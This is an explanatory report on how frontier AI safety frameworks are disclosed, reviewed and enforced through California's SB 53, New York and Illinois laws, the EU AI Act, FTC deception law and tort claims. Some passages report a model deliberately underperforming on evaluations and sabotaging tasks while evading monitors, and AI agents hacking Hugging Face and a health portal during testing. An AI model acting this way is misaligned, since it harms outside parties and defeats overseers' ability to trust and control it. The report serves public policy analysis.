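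It is also debatable whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard, though it certainly specified safeguards. By 18 August it required stronger isolation for programs written by models, and it required networks on which a single break-in would not give access to the internet. Monitors inspected the model's internal activity as it produced each word or part of a word, and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Investigators that found a likely breach of a critical security boundary paged staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI stopped Astra workloads that did not meet its security requirements, and a significant number were still on hold on 18 August.

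A standard should also specify how good the safeguards must be. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would have passed a 90% standard, but under a 95% standard OpenAI would have needed to show that other safeguards made up the difference. Under the framework, staff should set such a figure for each safeguard, so one may exist, but OpenAI did not give it alongside the result. OpenAI also did not set out a general standard for Critical models in any of the three posts. Outsiders can see that OpenAI took many precautions, but they cannot check them against a rule that existed beforehand.

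The posts also leave out who made the decisions. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, without saying what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the chief executive or a delegate approved the release, or whether the board's committee reviewed it. These steps may all have taken place.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. When it declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI had said only that it expected to revise the text before this point, and no one outside the company could have required it to do so, even if it had promised.

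At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI had apparently still not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by then.

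OpenAI's practice is now stricter than its framework in several ways. For example, OpenAI says that frontier training should have no live internet access. But a practice announced only in a blog post is even easier to drop than a rule in the framework, because OpenAI wouldn't have to amend anything. The November post also says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under version 2 the group reviews every release that the framework covers.

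### What the public is told

Developers usually describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards in a long document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on the day the model was released. The public had known for almost four weeks that Astra might be Critical, but most of the detailed evidence came too late for anyone outside OpenAI to argue against the release.

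In the card, OpenAI is fairly frank that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. This is an important weakness because monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release the model. OpenAI considers it acceptable because Astra evaded the monitors mostly when told to, and because it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests. Readers can follow this argument, but they would need access to the model and the monitors to test it.

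Publishing the card also let OpenAI correct it in public. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company added a warning that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in all settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to training. That test used decoy targets to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but the result would mean less if training had prepared Astra for something similar. The card's summary now points readers to these limitations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at release, reported the same favourable findings without that warning.

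Anthropic publishes Risk Reports as part of its framework. Each report covers everything the company has deployed, whereas a system card describes one model, so the reports are better for noticing risks that no single release creates. Anthropic has gradually refined the rules for when it must update them between scheduled reports.

Both companies withhold information. OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property, and Anthropic described its published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as the "external-facing version". There is good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a monitoring system would help people avoid it. But readers cannot tell whether something was left out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

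An outside reviewer who has seen the full text can at least say whether a report omits anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes such a statement about its pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR declared that, except where the report said otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this places almost no burden on a company, and one from an independent reader would make the companies' own redacted reports more credible.

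### How independent the reviewers are

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate the company's claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. But under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI seeks these assessments only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

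The reviewers also work on the company's terms. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In return, METR got valuable access, including to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Readers cannot check whether OpenAI used its approval only to protect secrets, and a communications department normally has other concerns too.

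OpenAI went further in November with its embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

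Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

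Some researchers think the access OpenAI gives evaluators falls well short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had spoken of. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that the evaluators' access is narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

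How much these limits matter depends on what the evaluators are looking for. An expert with the code and the training data can find a faulty monitor without reading anyone's messages. But to find out that managers rushed a test or ignored the Safety Advisory Group, evaluators would probably need to talk freely to the people involved. None of the four projects, as ITPro describes them, checks whether OpenAI followed its own decision procedure. The external auditor that OpenAI agreed to at the White House in September might come closer to doing so, as might the audits and whistleblower protections that some laws require.

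### Scores for texts and scores for conduct

Several studies have tried to score developers from outside, some on what a company has written and others on what it has done. A company can score well on one and badly on the other.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the texts of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

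These figures show that the frameworks are much less complete than their counterparts in older industries. The comparison is demanding because an aircraft maker can use decades of accident records to estimate how often a part will fail, while an AI developer has no such record for engineered pandemics. The study also cannot show whether anybody follows the procedures, so a company could raise its score just by writing a better document.

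Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

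The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so the eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. A company that guards its weights well may prefer to say little about how it does so. A company could also describe an excellent programme that its staff neglect.

OpenAI's 83% on the White House commitments and the 35% that was the best score for any framework measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the company's conduct is better than its written policies. Several of the commitments were fairly easy to keep, such as doing research on the risks AI poses to society, whereas frameworks earned credit for detailed procedures that no company had fully adopted.

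The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses both what companies write and what they do. A panel of outside experts grades each company in several areas, including its safety framework, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The July 2026 edition, published after Anthropic rewrote its policy, recorded the weakened pledges to pause.

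A single letter grade makes the companies easy to compare, but it can hide a large difference between the strength of a company's framework and its conduct. The grades also depend on the judgement of a small panel, which has more information about companies that answer the questionnaire. The institute itself campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, although outside experts assign the grades.

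Astra shows what all these methods can miss. Researchers studying texts would credit OpenAI for its rule to halt development, whether or not it halted, and those studying public conduct would probably credit it for three detailed posts and a partial pause. A researcher would need the Safety Advisory Group's records to learn whether the group supported restarting the large training run on 28 August. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can demand those records and employees can ask for a summary, but nobody else is entitled to either.

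## How public authorities enforce the frameworks

A developer that broke its safety framework in 2025 risked little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes under California law also breaks that law, and the state can sue it for a penalty.

Legislators can turn a developer's promise into a legal duty without writing any safety standards. California requires each large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, however modest its commitments are. The European Union also specifies much of what a framework should cover. Under older consumer law, a company that advertises a precaution it doesn't take may be misleading the public. In each case, a public official can enforce the promise on behalf of the people at risk and doesn't need their permission to settle or drop the case.

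### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The Act does not specify how strict the developer must be on any of them. For example, the developer only has to describe its approach to third-party assessment.

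The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The casualty threshold is broader than the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which does not count injuries.

The definition is narrow in the model behavior it covers. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid in which a gang directs the model step by step seems to fall outside the definition, because people are overseeing the model.

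A large developer violates the Act if it:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the authorities;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

A company that makes a false statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no equivalent defence for failing to follow its framework, so even an honest lapse could be a violation. The penalty for each violation depends on its seriousness and cannot exceed $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company skips a required test and sells the model for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100.

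Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act gives users and bystanders no private right of action. They can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the Office will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027.

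A developer can still change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. Taken literally, this rule would let a company drop a test, release the model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the version on its website at the time.

Breaches may also be hard to discover. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, legislators removed mandatory third-party audits from the bill in its final weeks, which left detection almost entirely to insiders willing to speak. Developers must still publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the general approach, arguing that companies hold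 much of the relevant expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices and concentrate on checking their claims. But it also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which this checking depends on.

### What employees can claim

SB 53 does give some of developers' employees a legal claim. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. If the company retaliates, they can sue.

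Suppose Priya runs a developer's biological tests, tells the Attorney General that her employer skipped one, and loses her job. She must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, a judge can order temporary relief, which an appeal doesn't suspend. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

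If Priya wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53 as giving whistleblowers a private right of action. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and fees. That may be right about SB 53 itself, but the Act also preserves remedies under other laws, so Priya might be able to seek damages under California's general whistleblower statute.

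She can bring a claim only for retaliation. She can't ask the court to order the missing test, and these provisions don't protect her if she goes to a newspaper. A colleague in sales who noticed the same lapse would have to rely on the general statute. Similarly, a law might protect a neighbour who told Ana that Ben had stopped visiting her mother, but leave it to Ana to make him go.

The protection still matters to the public, because someone like Priya may be the only person who knows about the breach. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

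### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The European Union's AI Act regulates models with "systemic risk", its term for risks on a very large scale. The accompanying Code of Practice offers companies a detailed way to comply.

| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
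| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
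| EU Code of Practice | Write and follow a safety framework; send the AI Office a report on each model | The Commission, when it judges compliance with the AI Act | None of its own | Published July 2025 |

Illinois adopted a requirement for third-party safety auditors that California had dropped. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315, passed in 2026, as the first law in the country with such a requirement. An auditor can ask to see the records of a test that the company said it had carried out, so detecting a breach no longer depends entirely on an insider coming forward.

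The European penalties are much larger than those under SB 53. The Commission could fine a developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, whereas the Attorney General's only remedy under SB 53 is a penalty.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it has met its duties. The Act also gives a formal role to one group of users, businesses that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, by letting them lodge complaints against the model's provider. They cannot insist on a particular result, but they have a procedure, which an ordinary user in California does not.

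Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three American laws, don't regard them as sufficient. In September, they asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document California requires and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Code. It keeps its older Preparedness Framework partly for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". It says the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the amount of computing power named in a statute. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling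 Policy.

A company has a sensible reason to put some promises in a separate document that the law does not cover. If it can be fined for breaking anything in its framework, it will want to include only promises it is sure it can keep. The separate document lets it attempt harder or more experimental things that it might not promise at all if the law covered them.

But the arrangement may leave some of the most important promises outside SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework restricts deployment but has no express rule to halt *development* of a "Critical" model, which was the rule at issue with Astra. The conditions for lowering safeguards after a rival's release are also only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes in the newer document that it "may" seek input from independent experts, so it could consult nobody and still comply. Anthropic's promises to delay a highly capable model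 under certain conditions are in its voluntary policy, so California's requirement doesn't cover them unless Anthropic repeats them in its compliance document.

The separation between OpenAI's two documents may not be complete. OpenAI says they "together describe" its practices, and in the newer one it refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details on how it approves releases. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, which is also a fair description of the Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General could argue that a company can't decide which of its protocols count by giving them a different title. OpenAI could reply that the Act requires *a* framework and that it has said which one that is.

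SB 53's rule against misleading statements is harder to avoid because it covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear. A company that says in a voluntary document that it runs tests it has stopped running could violate this rule without breaching its compliance document.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under its long-standing policy, it needs to establish three things for deception:

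1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who interpreted it that way were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning it was likely to affect what consumers chose to buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered a loss. For years it has brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which, like safety frameworks, few customers read and the law may not have required. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

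A safety framework could support a similar case if it made a specific promise. "An outside laboratory tests every model above this threshold" is either true or false, but "We deploy only when safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" is mostly a judgement, which the company would say it had made honestly. Breaking a promise that was sincere when made is not in itself deception, so the FTC would have a much stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or left it on its website after abandoning the practice.

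The parties would dispute materiality. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday probably didn't choose it for its pathogen testing, but a hospital or bank that compared several developers' frameworks before signing a contract might well have relied on them. The FTC normally presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, so the company might have to show that the claim didn't matter to its customers.

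The Joint Commitment that six companies signed at the White House raises the same issues. An authority would find it difficult to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". It could more easily act against a signatory that never hired the promised external auditor but kept telling customers that it honoured the commitment.

Even a successful deception case would have limits. The FTC usually obtains an order against a first offender and can seek civil penalties if the company violates that order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. And the law on deception protects people who might be misled, and a bystander who has never heard of the framework is unlikely to be one of them. The FTC's power over *unfair* practices may suit bystanders better. It applies to a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that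 the practice's benefits don't outweigh, whether or not the company promised anything.

The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, but such investigations can take years, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

### A missing test

Suppose a large developer called Halden promises that an independent laboratory will test the safeguards on any model above its biological threshold before release. In March 2027 a new model crosses the threshold. The laboratory is busy for six weeks and a competitor is about to release something similar, so Halden releases the model without the test, and nobody is hurt. Halden sells the model in the United States and Europe.

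If Halden made the promise in its compliance document, then in California it has failed to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million without proving that anyone was misled or that the model was dangerous. Halden's report on the new model must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. If Halden truthfully reports that they weren't, it gives the Attorney General evidence of the violation, while falsely claiming that the laboratory tested the model would probably be another violation.

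New York could bring much the same case, also for up to $1 million if this is Halden's first violation there. In Illinois, the required auditor would have a good chance of noticing that the laboratory's report was missing.

The European Commission can't fine Halden for breaking the Code of Practice, but it can ask whether Halden evaluated the model properly and reduced its systemic risks, as the AI Act requires. The Code calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. A six-week wait would probably not be a good enough excuse. If Halden has signed the Code, it could no longer rely on the Code to show that it had complied with the Act, and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own tests were adequate.

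The FTC would need to show deception. It might succeed if Halden left the promise on its website while it sold the untested model.

If Halden had made the promise only in its voluntary framework, and its compliance document said it "may" consult outside experts, California's Attorney General would no longer have a straightforward case, because Halden would have done everything its compliance document requires. The Attorney General could still argue that the voluntary framework meets the statutory definition, or that Halden made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but both arguments would be harder to win. Halden could answer the second by saying it made the promise reasonably and in good faith, before it knew the laboratory would be busy. New York's Attorney General would face similar difficulties.

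Little would change in Europe. The Commission would still consider whether Halden had assessed the risk properly, and the Code calls for outside evaluation regardless of what Halden wrote in its documents. The FTC's case would hardly change either, since a voluntary document can mislead consumers as easily as a compulsory one.

Moving one sentence from one document to the other therefore matters a great deal under the state laws and very little under the others. If Halden had fired Priya for reporting the missing test, her position would also be weaker in the second version, because she would need reasonable cause to believe there had been a violation or a specific danger. The people the test was meant to protect could not demand it under these laws in either version.

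### The Midas Project's allegation

A real dispute of this kind arose five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cyber capability. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The safeguards were against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

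OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

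Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted the evidence about autonomy. An earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

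That last argument seems right as a matter of fairness. An ambiguous promise constrains a company very little if the company can decide what it means when the need arises. But in a lawsuit, a judge would interpret the framework, and might accept OpenAI's reading if the text reasonably allowed it. The Midas Project had no way to bring the question to a judge and could only publish its complaint. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

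The allegation concerned the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could also argue that the rule isn't in the document it keeps for California. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as a voluntary plan that the company chooses and may change, but may not violate or lie about.

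### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

The most important enforcement so far followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and it relied mainly on older law. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Wiener, who wrote the Act, called this a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

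The definitions help explain the gap. A critical safety incident generally involves a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in caused none of these. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

States other than California, New York and Illinois acted first. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of internal hacking tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely.

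California opened its own investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

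According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI told it the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

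Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. This makes the case relevant to the frameworks, because the state is treating OpenAI's statements about safety as something the public was entitled to believe. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

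OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards. Myrow reports that OpenAI has also denied obstructing the investigation and said it had found no other incident as severe. The state disagrees, citing an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

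California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. For 80 incidents and the two OpenAI entities named, that would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if a judge counted each person misled as a separate violation, as California courts have done in some consumer cases. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing how the company operates.

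A court order could do more for the public than any fine. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require safeguards such as better monitoring of AI agents. He also expected the exchange of evidence before trial to produce a fuller account of what had happened. Bonta could obtain records that no user, rival or researcher is entitled to see. But if he settled before trial, much of that evidence might remain private.

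California's case against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own public disclosures, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. Other developers may therefore decide to disclose less, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned. The state can reasonably answer that it also accuses OpenAI of withholding information and discouraging employees from speaking up. A company that could avoid lawsuits by publishing its failures would also have little reason to prevent them.

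When California went to court, at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, mainly children. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida has also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted it, the injunction would impose the kind of outside checking that California removed from its bill.

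No court had ruled on California's allegations when the state filed its case.

### Whether federal law could displace state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that conflicts with it. California's legislature specified that SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 also overrides newer city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

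CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge those laws in court or to withhold some funds, but it can't repeal them. To override them, Congress would have to pass a statute, or a court would have to find that they conflict with existing federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

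The Joint Commitment doesn't displace SB 53 either, because a voluntary promise to the White House is not a federal law.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the Act to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover conduct like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also suggested that the states' rules could become the blueprint for a national standard if Congress does not create a federal framework.

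SB 53 already allows some cooperation of this kind. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would still violate SB 53, and California's Attorney General could sue.

If a federal statute instead simply cancelled state AI laws, Halden's broken promise would no longer violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if it was in the compliance document. State consumer law might survive, depending on how Congress worded the statute, and the FTC would keep its powers. The European Commission could still act over models sold in Europe, so people in Sacramento might have to rely partly on the Commission to ensure that someone had tested the model.

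## What an injured user or bystander can claim

The laws that make developers follow their frameworks leave enforcement to public officials. A person injured by a model has to rely on older law, in which a framework is usually only evidence. The table sets out four routes in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered and many of the lawsuits are under way.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Can a bystander use it? |
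|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding promise, a breach of it, and a loss the breach caused | Rarely |
| Consumer protection | A misleading statement or unfair practice, and money or property lost because of it | Rarely |
| Negligence | A duty to take care, a failure to take reasonable care, and an injury the failure caused | Yes, if the company owed them a duty |
| Product liability | A defective design or missing warning that caused the injury | Yes |

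Halden, the invented developer that skipped its promised laboratory test, can illustrate the differences. Suppose this time an attacker uses the untested model to make a toxic gas. The gas injures Omar, who pays for Halden's chatbot, and Ruth, who has never used it.

### Contract

Omar entered a contract with Halden when he signed up and accepted its terms of service, but he can sue for breach only if that contract includes the promise to test. Developers normally post their frameworks online without asking customers to agree to them. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, stated that they were the entire agreement with the user, apart from terms for particular services. They required users to follow OpenAI's usage policies but did not require OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework.

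OpenAI's terms left users little to recover. The company provided its services "as is" and told users not to treat the answers as their only source of truth. It capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, so someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $240. Courts don't always enforce such limits. In California, a company can't use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and a minor can usually cancel a contract.

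Omar might argue instead that he relied on the framework. Courts sometimes enforce a clear promise, even without a contract, if someone reasonably acted on it and suffered a loss. But Omar would need to have read the framework, and Halden could point out that it had reserved the right to change the framework. A hospital buying access to the model could avoid these problems by writing the promise into its own contract.

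Ruth has no contract with Halden. She can sue under someone else's contract only if benefiting people like her was a strong enough purpose of the parties who made it. For example, if Ana paid Ben to look after her mother, a court might let the mother sue Ben herself. Halden, however, made its promise on a website, to nobody in particular and for no payment.

### Consumer protection

To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, Omar must have lost money or property. If he complains of a misleading statement, he must normally show that he relied on it. He could say that he chose Halden over a cheaper rival because of the laboratory test. Even then, he could recover only money he had paid and ask for a court order, not compensation for his damaged lungs. Another California statute lets consumers claim damages, but only if they buy or lease something, so it may not cover users of a free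 chatbot. Ruth has a weaker case than Omar under both statutes because she didn't buy anything or rely on any statement.

A safety framework is less useful than an advertising slogan to an injured user who claims to have been misled, because few customers read frameworks. In a 2009 case about cigarette advertising, California's Supreme Court held that a smoker who had seen a long campaign need not identify the particular advertisements that misled him. A company that tells the public for years that its chatbot is safe risks similar claims.

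State lawsuits against OpenAI follow this approach. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight filed on 14 October, in which attorneys general mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims. Examples include an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the minimum ages OpenAI gave for its app. A parent choosing an app for a child is far more likely to see an age rating than a capability threshold.

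### Negligence

Ruth has a better chance with a negligence claim, which doesn't require a promise. She has to show that Halden owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

Halden's framework could help Ruth show that the danger was foreseeable, because Halden can't easily deny foreseeing a chemical attack after publishing a plan to prevent one. The framework also shows that Halden knew of a precaution and thought it feasible. However, Ruth must prove that the missing test would have prevented her injury. If the laboratory would have approved the model anyway, Halden broke its promise, but the breach did not cause her injury.

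The hardest part for Ruth may be showing that Halden owed her a duty at all. California law generally requires people to use ordinary care, but they usually have no duty to protect one person from another unless they have a special relationship with one of them. Ruth would argue that Halden created the danger by releasing the model, and Halden would blame the attacker.

Ruth could add that Halden voluntarily took on the task of protecting people like her. Courts sometimes hold someone liable for doing such a task carelessly, if the carelessness increased the danger or if others relied on the task being done. This rule applies more easily to a company that runs a safety test badly than to one that announces a test and never starts it. Ruth's case would be stronger if, for example, a government agency had cancelled its own test because Halden promised one.

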